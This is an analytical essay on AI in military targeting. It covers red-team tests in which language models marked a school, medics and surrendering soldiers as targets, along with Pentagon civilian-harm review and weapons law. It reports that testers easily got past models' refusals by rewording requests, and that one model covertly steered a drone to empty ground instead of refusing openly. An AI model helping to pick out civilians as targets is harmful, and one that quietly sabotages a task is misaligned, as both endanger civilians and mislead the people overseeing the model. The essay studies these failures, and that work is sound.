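These cases are comparatively easy because a seller who knows the buyer is making poison gas knows roughly what will follow. Cloud storage and language models, by contrast, have thousands of harmless uses. To convict someone at Microsoft, a prosecutor would have to connect stored calls to particular unlawful attacks, show that the storage made a substantial difference, and prove that this person knew. Recording a population's calls may violate human rights and data protection law, but it is not by itself a war crime.

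When a company learns of the use therefore matters. In May 2025 Microsoft could say that it had found nothing. After the August reports and its own discovery in September, that would have been much harder to say about the same services, so switching them off also reduced its legal risk. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Irish data protection regulator to examine the processing, which the council alleges "facilitated war crimes, crimes against humanity, and genocide". The regulator cannot convict anyone of war crimes, but it may be able to demand records that journalists could not get.

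The strike on the school at Minab is a weaker basis for finding Anthropic complicit than one might expect from the number of dead. There may have been no war crime for a supplier to assist unless a court accepts the UN mission's view that the failure went beyond negligence. Even then, a prosecutor would need to show what Claude contributed to the strike and what anyone at Anthropic knew of it.

The law discourages suppliers from monitoring their military customers closely, because what they learn can later serve as proof of knowledge. A company that cannot see how its products are used can argue that it did not know. Some legal systems limit that defence by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a supplier can usually cite secrecy rules or customer privacy as an honest reason for not looking. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which Microsoft says it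 follows, companies should check for human rights risks and check more thoroughly in a war, but the principles are not binding. A legislature could make those checks compulsory for suppliers to armed forces, so that a company that chose not to look would be breaking the law.

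## Tests of whether AI models will pick out civilians as targets

A supplier that cannot see how a military customer uses its model can still test the model before handing it over. Two published experiments have checked whether language models choose civilians or civilian buildings when asked for targets. In the newer one, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), most models supplied targets on request, and several marked the school at Minab as a target. Both experiments test a model's willingness to help with an attack and its ability to tell civilians from combatants, without separating the two.

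### Drone pictures and satellite images

Vals AI is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, and its customers include parts of the US government. Its researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov ran three sets of tests on 14 commercially available models from eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines.

For the first set, the researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine and saved images from almost 200 camera positions to imitate the view from attack, bomber and observation drones. The scene contained trenches, soldiers and armoured vehicles, as well as villages, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They asked each model to draw boxes around military targets and counted the responses with at least one box. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*,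 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro drew a box in 79% of responses to plain requests, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in 73% and its Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* gives a figure of 6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The 71% figure includes boxes drawn around tanks as well as medics, so it is not the rate at which Opus 5.5 targeted civilians. However, in images released with the study, the model had marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians as targets. Several models also marked surrendering soldiers, whom humanitarian law forbids attacking.

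In the second set, the models only had to report whether a drone image showed any people. Each time a model reported someone, the next image showed the same place after a simulated strike, with craters and people lying motionless. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, gives the results over more than 30 rounds. GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in round 7, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in round 9 and Opus 5.5 in round 18. Five other models continued to the end.

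A rescue team could ask a model to report people in a picture, so the first answer reveals little about the model. The purpose is much clearer after several pictures of bodies, and the models differed widely in their responses.

For the third set, the researchers used real satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, taken before American missiles destroyed the school. They asked the models to identify military targets by giving coordinates or drawing boxes, and sometimes limited them to three targets. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, a model was counted as marking the school if its box covered the building or its point fell inside the building's outline.

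Each model had 32 trials with plain requests, and Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of them. With so few trials, chance has a large effect on the percentages. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 22/32 and n = 32, the range is 51% to 82%. The last column of the table gives the ranges for the other models, calculated with the same formula.

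| Model | Marked at least one target in drone images | Marked the school | 95% range for the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 69% | 51–82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 41% | 26–58% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% | 34% | 20–52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 31% | 18–49% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 0–11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 0% | 0–11% |

OpenAI's third model, GPT-6 Luna, never marked the school either. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be due to chance. If both had the same true rate, a difference this large would appear less than once in 100 such comparisons. OpenAI's zeros don't prove that its models would never mark the school, because a model that marked it one time in ten would still have a 3% chance of never marking it in 32 trials.

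These ranges allow only for chance variation in the answers about one school. They do not show how often a model would mark other schools, most of which are not next to a naval base. Some models' training data may also have included news reports that named Minab, which could have shifted their answers in either direction.

The experiment did not recreate the American decision, because Centcom's planners had an old record that called the building a naval facility, whereas the models had recent images and no such record. The experiment also does not show that Claude helped to select the school in February. It is some evidence that a recent image would not have been enough for software to catch the error, since Opus 5.5 had one and usually marked the school anyway. But the researchers asked the models to find targets, not to rule any out. A model that overlooks a playground when searching for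 military sites might notice it when asked to check a list of targets for schools.

### Changes within a year and the developers' replies

How often models marked targets changed sharply between generations. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%, so the rate does not automatically rise as models become more capable.

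Vals AI links the increase for Anthropic's models to a new version of Claude's "constitution", the document that describes how the model should behave. The new version, which Anthropic published in January 2026, leaves out the earlier one's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Anthropic changed much else between the two models. Sonnet 5.5 also came after the new constitution, yet it marked targets in drone images half as often as Opus 5.5. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, which carries a Bloomberg report, Anthropic's spokesperson did not directly answer questions about the document's effect.

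Anthropic called the results "not acceptable". Its spokesperson said the examples clearly broke the company's rules, that it bans users who do such things, and that it had begun work on further safeguards before the study appeared. He also said the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in a real military operation. OpenAI said it forbids these uses of its public models, suspends offending accounts and is developing safeguards that cover drones. Google said its models are not designed for such purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg, and the Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report.

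Banning users helps only if the company notices what they are doing, and it does not work for models that anyone can download and run. Automatic filters could stop a request before the model answers, and developers already use them against requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks. No filter blocked any request in the study. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) had described new filters against the misuse of Claude for surveillance and weapons development. These may detect attempts to write weapons software but not a request to mark a picture.

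Jaff and Ozerov acknowledge that they did not connect any model to a weapon or ask one to decide on a strike. They also did not measure accuracy on a battlefield, compliance with the law or performance in American military procedures. They could not test the Pentagon's government versions of some models, which may refuse less often or recognise more. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) adds that Vals AI considers general-purpose models still too slow for live targeting. The researchers worry more that people will use these models to label battlefield footage for training smaller systems, which could inherit any confusion between soldiers and medics.

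### War games with older models

Drinkall's 2025 benchmark tested how language models choose targets in text, so errors in reading pictures cannot explain its results. The models played rival nations in a simulated crisis and chose actions over several turns. Drinkall ran 90 simulations set in three regions, using GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Their developers have since released much stronger models, so the results describe an older generation.

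Drinkall used two legal measures. The civilian target rate is how often a model chose to attack civilian objects. The dual-use target rate is how often it chose to attack objects with both civilian and military functions, such as power stations. Humanitarian law has no dual-use category, so a power station is either a military objective or a civilian object, and attacking it may be lawful if it is a military objective. He counts these choices because they require especially careful weighing of civilian harm.

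His two moral measures are the average and the highest number of simulated civilian deaths from the actions a model chooses. He based them on the "non-combatant casualty value", an American limit on expected civilian deaths. The defence secretary or the president must approve any strike expected to exceed it.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini-2.5's 0.90. Simulated deaths averaged 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across the simulations, average deaths rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall's method assigns the deaths to each action, so the figures are useful for comparing models but do not forecast a real toll. The rise is still informative, because a single-question test would not have shown it.

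Drinkall qualifies the word "breach" because only people can violate humanitarian law. His rates measure how often a model leaned towards an action that would put the person who approved it at risk of a violation. He did not test any system adapted for military use. He also left out the law on resort to force, so a model that started an unprovoked war but attacked only military targets would have a civilian target rate of zero.

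### Willingness and recognition

A model can avoid marking a school because it refuses to look for targets, or because it looks for them and recognises the school. The share of trials in which it marks the school combines the two:

chance of marking the school = chance of answering × chance of marking it when answering

Suppose one model refuses 95% of requests but marks the school as a target every time it answers, while another always answers and marks the school 5% of the time. Both mark the school in 5% of trials, but the second would be useful to an air force, while the first would give an attacker little help, though its rare answers are terrible.

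The results for Claude show how much depends on how often a model marks any target at all. If the rates for marking any target come from comparable trials, Opus 4.5 could have marked the school in at most 6% of its responses, even if it mistook every school for a barracks. Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of its responses and the school in 69%, or about three-quarters of the responses in which it marked anything. The published rates do not show whether it was better or worse than Opus 4.5 at recognising schools.

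The same uncertainty affects the zeros for OpenAI's models. Vals AI's researchers easily overcame most refusals by altering the requests, and OpenAI's three models then marked the school in 28% to 41% of trials. With the same change, the rate for Opus 5.5, which was already answering, rose only from 69% to 72%. This suggests that OpenAI's models had avoided the school mainly by refusing, and that they were far from perfect at recognizing it. The comparison is rough, because the altered requests may also have made some models less careful about what they marked.

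If a later model recognised every school and so never marked one as a target, it would be safer in that respect. It would also be more useful for strikes, and total civilian deaths could rise if commanders ordered more of them.

In its own tests in September, Anthropic set out to measure skill, not refusal. One task was to work out where a photo was taken. Its Mythos Preview model had a median error of 37 km across 6,000 photos, compared with 151 km for top players of GeoGuessr, an online game with a similar task. Anthropic treats such scores as a warning about misuse, but an intelligence agency searching for a hostage could see them as a reason to buy the model.

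### Different tests for a public chatbot and an army

The developer of a public chatbot usually doesn't know who is using it. The user may belong to an armed group and have no lawyer or commander to review the answer before an attack. Refusal is therefore an important safeguard, and tests should measure how often a model helps pick out civilians as targets when the request is plain, when it is disguised, and when the purpose of a long task becomes clear only gradually.

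These tests should also count needless refusals. Human rights researchers used satellite images to count the impact sites around the school at Minab. A chatbot that refused every question about a military compound would hinder such work but would score very well on a test that counts only refusals.

Albeu reports on a variant of Vals AI's survey test in which the models also chose where the drone went next. After several rounds of simulated strikes, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon steered the drone only to empty places instead of refusing openly. For an army, any unexpected refusal is a fault, but a hidden one is worse. In a real operation, officers who received only pictures of empty ground might conclude that the whole area was empty and shell it. A supplier to armed forces should test whether its model refuses openly, so that people know they need another source.

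The army also needs separate error rates for civilians marked as targets and for combatants missed, measured on the version it will use. A single average could hide that a model works well in open country but badly in towns. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares such weapons with self-driving cars. Waymo collected millions of miles of driving data and tested its cars under human supervision, but they still work only in limited, carefully mapped areas. Armies fight in places they have mapped less well, against opponents who try to deceive them.

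The more widely a model will be used, the more tests it needs. If a model searches a country with 50,000 schools and wrongly marks one in 1,000, it will put 50 schools on the target list. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than that, testers would need to run the model on about 3,000 different schools and find no errors. Thirty-two trials on one school cannot show this.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for international talks in Geneva, argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it and that these systems are hard to test by traditional methods. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law, write that developers' safety tests generally leave out international law and military decision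 support. They want states to test the model together with its data, screens, operators, command structure and pace of work, because a test without time pressure does not reproduce the haste of real targeting.

### Limits of testing the model alone

The right answer to a test question can depend on facts the picture doesn't show, such as who is using a building. Soldiers may turn an empty school into a barracks, and displaced families may shelter in a former barracks. Vals AI could count a mark on the Minab school as an error because other evidence had established what the building was. People checking a model's answer during a war may not have such evidence.

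A test of the model also doesn't cover the choices people make about a correctly identified target, such as how many civilian deaths to accept, which bomb to use and how long to spend on review. Staff may spend less time on that review after a good test score because they think they no longer need to check.

An exercise could measure how haste affects the staff who review targets. Organisers could put 20 known civilian sites on a practice list of 1,000 targets and count how many the staff approve, first with a week for the review and then with a day. If staff approved four in the week and 12 in the day, with the same model each time, the extra eight would be the effect of haste. But staff who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than they would in a war. The results would also hold only for the rules set for the exercise, and commanders can change their rules within hours,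 as the Israeli military did on 7 October 2023.

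## The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme: review of how force is used

In 2022 the Pentagon began building a programme to examine parts of an attack that software tests do not cover, such as who is in the building, how strong the evidence is, which bomb to use and whom the strike harmed. These questions are the same whether or not AI proposed the target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut most of the programme's staff, around the time Maven became central to American operations.

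### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

The Biden administration built the programme after a strike on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. A Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard and killed ten civilians. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) lists the dead as three men and seven children, the youngest aged two.

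American forces had followed the car for about eight hours. According to a New York Times timeline in the NZ Herald, men unloaded jugs at a compound at 11:19 a.m., while an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies, according to intelligence reports. Commanders did not know that the compound was the aid organisation's headquarters. Later, men loaded the car with packages that analysts took for explosives. The military's investigation concluded that the packages were probably water containers.

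The missile hit the car the crew had aimed at, so no test of the drone or the missile would have revealed the mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He told reporters that the intelligence was probably sound, and that the mistake was connecting it to that house and that car. The teams operating the aircraft could add context only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. General Said also found that the video, when examined carefully, showed signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch.

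He recommended a procedure against confirmation bias, better information sharing and a better check for civilians. Army Times (2021) reports that he also wanted a "red team" to work beside the strike team and question its conclusions.

Said called the Kabul strike "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions from it about drone strikes in general. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this, and the military's own files support the objection. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of its confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war in the Middle East. In one case, a supposed car bomb was a family fleeing the fighting. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces struck a building after a man seemed to be dragging an "unknown heavy object", which was actually a child, into a fighting position there.

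The public learned slowly what the military knew about the Kabul strike. Analysts reported within minutes that it might have killed civilians, and within three hours they assessed that at least three children had died. But hours after the strike, officials still said there were "no indications" of civilian harm, according to Truthout. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) reports that the newspaper had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages of Centcom's investigation.

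### How the programme was meant to work

Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the Defense Department was to complete by September 2025. In December 2023, the department issued DoDI 3000.17, a department-wide instruction that set out lasting policy and responsibilities. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, notes that federal law requires a policy on civilian casualties and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

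Before a strike, the teams map the civilian surroundings, assess who is present and propose less risky options. In an NPR interview, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, Bowman (2026) describes staff watching people enter and leave a building to work out whether it is a headquarters or a school. Staff also ask whether a smaller bomb would do, and some act as a red team. In Kabul, a map of aid offices might have led analysts to interpret the jugs differently.

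After a strike, assessment cells in the regional commands examine reports of harm. The plan also called for a single database of incidents, investigations and payments to victims. The Center supports the commands with research and training, and its staff can help a command that has little recent experience of air strikes.

The commander still decides whether to strike. A team can recommend a smaller bomb or a different hour, but the Los Angeles Times reports that the team's review was routine in recent years, not mandatory. The programme does not cover whether the United States has a right to use force at all.

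### The cuts and the case for them

In early 2025 Hegseth asked the heads of 11 commands to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping one small office near Washington, and ending the programme. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that nine chose the 65% cut, the smallest reduction offered, and the other two asked to keep everything. Because every option was a reduction, the nine may not have wanted a smaller programme. Centcom pressed to keep all 16 of its staff and said it needed at least nine of them.

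Hegseth cut much more than 65%. The reported figures differ, partly because they cover different groups of staff. The Czech news site Natoaktual.cz cites Politico's figures, and The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* cites The Intercept's.

| Staff | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | ProPublica | just under 200 | about two dozen, some part-time |
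| Whole programme | Bowman | more than 150 | about two dozen |
| Whole programme | Natoaktual.cz | about 200 | fewer than 40 |
| Several teams | Los Angeles Times | not given; cut of roughly 90% | fewer than 20 |
| Centcom | ProPublica | 16 | 1 |
| Centcom | Los Angeles Times | 10 | 1 |
| The Center | The New Republic | 40 | 9 |

Hegseth has long argued that lawyers and bureaucrats restrict soldiers too much, and he promised generals an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The argument has some basis, because a commander who waits for another check may lose a target that goes on to kill soldiers or civilians. The Army's leadership called the programme redundant. The Pentagon told Politico that it was reviewing the structure and would move the functions into the combat commands. That could be sensible, since staff who sit with the planners can raise doubts early.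 But the programme had already put staff in the commands, and the cuts removed nearly all of them at Centcom.

In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding the programme to 70 full-time posts, roughly what the 65% cut would have left. Bowman reported at the end of August that Hegseth had not yet approved the proposal. No American delegation attended a multinational meeting on protecting civilians hosted by NATO's headquarters in September, although the United States had co-founded the effort (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). Congress may apply more pressure in 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Adam Smith, a critic of the cuts, is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee.

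### What the inspector general found

According to the inspector general's report of May 2026, the programme was making progress but was behind schedule before the cuts. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (the report gives both numbers), but by the end of September it had fully completed none. The steering committee of senior officials had met seven times by December 2024 and had not met again as of September 2025. Staff left or moved to other work, the Center lost many of its people and leaders, and the Army stopped funding the database and red-team instructors.

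Some of the failures had nothing to do with Hegseth. The steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, and slow hiring delayed much of the work. The Joint Staff, which supports the military's top officers, never set a standard for how certain the intelligence must be before an officer may treat a target as positively identified. The lack of a standard matters because analysts in the Kabul case were too sure of a wrong identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked for common terminology, not a standard of certainty.

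The database also needed repair. An appendix to the report says user testing had found it unusable, though the report describes it as on track for first use on 1 October 2025, so the Army would have had to fix it as well as fund it.

The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction, which it must have by law. Colby answered that the department had appointed the required senior official and that the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the official must also oversee compliance and that the Center has duties to perform. The inspector general's recommendation that the department develop a plan to comply with the law was still unresolved when the report came out.

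Smith told the Army's leadership, "You are in violation of the law right now," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. A former head of harm assessments at the Center called the report a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026). Just Security notes concern about the inspector general's independence, because the administration had dismissed the previous one and the new one had past ties to it. No court has ruled on the legal question. The facts of the programme's decline are fairly well established, because the Joint Staff, which disputed many of the report's criticisms, kept the list of lost staff, meetings and funding in its own suggested wording.

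### Evidence that review prevents deaths

No published figures show how many deaths such reviews prevent. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals for the plan's effect and ways to measure it, but the Pentagon refused. Some officials had told the auditors they did not know what would count as improvement.

The main evidence is the testimony of commanders. Centcom's leaders wrote that the programme "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", and warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. They had an interest in keeping their staff, but their view is more credible because they were contradicting a defense secretary who, according to ProPublica, had expected them to agree with him. It is still an opinion about accuracy, with no count of civilians saved.

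The Kabul strike also supports the argument, because each of Said's recommendations addresses something that went wrong. However, the right checks are easier to identify after a disaster, and a red team might also have believed there were explosives.

Minab doesn't settle the question either, because it is unclear whether the review that Centcom's team never did would have exposed the error. Officials also told the Los Angeles Times that the review didn't happen partly because of a decision to keep the team out of planning. Adding posts would not help if commanders again leave the staff out of planning.

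Records of what each team advised and what the commander then changed would be better evidence than testimony. Auditors could use them to count the strikes that commanders cancelled after a team found a school or clinic.

### Delay, duplication and AI assistants

Critics are partly right that the programme duplicates existing work, because lawyers already review strikes and the rule of precautions already requires planners to verify targets. But a lawyer mainly judges whether the law allows an attack, given the facts in the file. The civilian-harm staff question those facts and look for a less dangerous way to get the same result. Said found no violation of the law in the Kabul strike, so legal advice alone would probably not have stopped it.

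Delay is a more serious problem, especially at the start of a war. If one target takes four hours to check, as assumed earlier for Minab, one person working ten hours a day would need 400 days to check 1,000 targets, and sixteen people would need 25 days. Even Centcom's full team could not have checked the whole Iran target list in the last days before the attack, though it could have checked many fixed sites in the months before. When soldiers face an immediate threat, there may be no time for a separate review, which is why Said wanted the red team to work alongside the strike team.

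Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and pulls staff away from their usual duties to deal with the harm. ProPublica's sources estimated that all the civilian-protection work cost around $80 million a year before the cuts, a tiny part of the defence budget.

*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up its civilian-harm work. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which retells that article, adds that service members use the Maven and AskSage systems to assess the civilian surroundings of targets. A defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection".

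Software could well help, since it can compare 1,000 sites with maps of schools and hospitals much faster than a small team. But nobody has published a comparison of the software with the staff it partly replaces. If Maven assesses a target's surroundings using the same records it used to recommend the target, it will repeat any errors in those records. The Kabul inquiry called for someone to challenge the strike team's conclusions, and a program that summarises the team's own data does not do that.

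### Records and the effect of AI

In May 2026 the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept points out that the unfunded database could have helped. It would also have needed people to investigate the reports. Bowman's sources said that scores of incidents in Iran deserved at least a first review. They said many of these involved Israeli strikes, which Israel would review itself.

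Other commands have the same difficulty. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, told Airwars that it had no infrastructure for handling casualty reports. According to The New Republic, cuts also left the command's team unable to identify the full scope of civilian harm in the capture of Maduro. The known toll of two civilians may therefore be incomplete.

These gaps make it impossible to judge AI by official casualty figures, because

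recorded deaths = actual deaths × share of deaths that investigators record

Suppose American strikes kill 100 civilians in one year and investigators record 50 of the deaths. The next year the military adopts new targeting software and dismisses most of the investigators. Strikes kill 150 civilians, but the remaining staff record only 30 of the deaths. A supporter of the software could in good faith cite the lower official toll as evidence that it protects civilians, even though actual deaths rose. If the Pentagon then rehired the investigators and the official toll went up, a critic could wrongly blame the software.

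Even a perfect count would not isolate the effect of AI, because the Pentagon expanded its use of Maven and cut its civilian-harm staff in the same period. If civilian deaths per strike then rose, the cause could be the software, the staff cuts or looser rules. A record of AI use in each strike would therefore also need to show whether anyone reviewed the danger to civilians.

Colby's proposal might restore part of the count. He wrote that keeping 35% of the programme would cover investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. All three tasks come after a strike, too late to prevent the deaths it causes.

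## What weapons reviews, treaties, AI laws and developers' policies examine

The civilian-harm staff whom Hegseth cut were supposed to examine strikes shortly before they took place. Most other safeguards apply much earlier, when an army buys a weapon or a company releases a model. At that stage nobody knows which buildings the system will help attack, or how many civilian deaths a commander will accept.

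| Instrument | What it examines | When | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare | During development, purchase or adoption | Lawyers of the state concerned |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Whether a weapon with autonomous functions works as intended and allows for human judgment | Before development and before fielding | Pentagon testers and senior officials |
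| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Which autonomous weapons to ban or restrict | Talks continue until 2028 | States, if they agree on rules |
| EU AI Act | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, except in purely military systems | Before sale and during use | Suppliers, users and regulators |
| Developers' risk frameworks | Whether a model has abilities that could cause catastrophic harm | Mainly before release | The developer |

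### Weapons reviews and software that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it has reviewed weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no outside body can overrule the result.

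Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review weapons covers decision-support software. Those who think it does argue that "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and that a program which proposes family homes as targets shapes how an army fights. Others consider such software an intelligence tool, like the maps and binoculars that armies use without legal review, and argue that reviewing every tool that informs a strike would extend the duty even to spreadsheets. A workable compromise would be to review any software whose output staff rely on to meet a legal duty, such as deciding whether a man is a combatant or forecasting civilian deaths. That would include Lavender, at least in the units where being marked by the program was reportedly enough to confirm someone as a target, and the formula that Israeli officers used to estimate how many people were in a building.

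Even a review of Lavender might have missed the most important factor, the settings that commanders chose later. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol says that a state need not foresee every misuse of a weapon, because almost any weapon can be misused. This is sensible for a rifle but less so for targeting software, because the harm it does depends heavily on such settings.

Suppose a program scores a million people, and lawyers approve it with a threshold that marks 10,000 people as targets, of whom 10% are civilians. An officer who is short of targets then lowers the threshold, and the program marks 40,000 people, of whom 25% are civilians. The number of wrongly marked civilians has risen from 1,000 to 10,000 without any change to the code.

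The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews recommends a new review when a state modifies a weapon. This works for a missile with a new warhead, but it is harder to apply to software updated every few weeks, and harder still to a numerical setting that an officer can change in a menu. Reviewers could instead approve a range of settings, much as aviation regulators certify an aircraft within limits on weight and speed. Going outside the range or replacing the underlying model would require a new review.

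A recent American rule on defences against drones contains part of this idea. Under a memorandum Hegseth signed in September 2026, a military service that has already checked a system's safety for a given use must check it again only if a significant change makes it riskier, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A rule like this would suit targeting software well if officials counted a lower threshold as a significant change.

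Other parts of the memorandum would suit it badly. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, are exempt from extensive review (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). A quick review is easier to justify for a system that targets incoming drones than for one that targets apartment blocks. The memorandum, which Hegseth reissued in November, covers only counter-drone systems (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

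### What Directive 3000.09 tests

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. According to *DoD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive* (Edwards, 2023), it is meant to prevent "unintended engagements" by reducing the failures that lead to them.

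The definition of "unintended engagement" limits what the directive can prevent. The 2012 text, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines it as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the "commander's intent". If a commander accepts 15 civilian deaths, his lawyers agree and the weapon kills 15 civilians, the engagement does not count as unintended. The directive's tests check whether the weapon does what the commander intended, but not whether he should have accepted that many deaths.

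Within those limits, the directive is fairly demanding. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or intended targets later change substantially, so the directive covers updates more clearly than Article 36 does.

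But the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. It also exempts systems from the senior approval if they defend bases or ships against sudden attack under an operator's supervision. A Patriot battery guarding a base seems to qualify, although Patriot has shot down friendly aircraft.

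The largest gap concerns programs such as Maven that only recommend targets to people. The directive does not cover them because they are not weapon systems. The officers who planned the strike on Minab could have fully followed the directive without anyone testing whether Maven detected old records.

### Attempts to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons systems. The deadline fell in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), which is almost a definition of technical safety. It also bars the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, according to the law firm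 Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Commanders are accountable for these obligations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The obligations mostly protect Americans, so civilians in a country under attack still depend on the law of war. The 2023 directive requires commanders and operators to follow that law, as Garamone (2023) notes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

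Members of Congress want to set limits by law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from choosing and killing a person without real human control. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would turn the 2023 directive into law. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, who supports putting the directive into law because the executive can otherwise reinterpret, waive or quietly revise it. But he calls the step insufficient because it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

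His second point is the stronger one. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so putting it into law would not create such a requirement. The law would also not cover Maven. AGORA's entry for the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes an existing duty to notify Congress of waivers, but a waiver matters only for a system that the directive covers.

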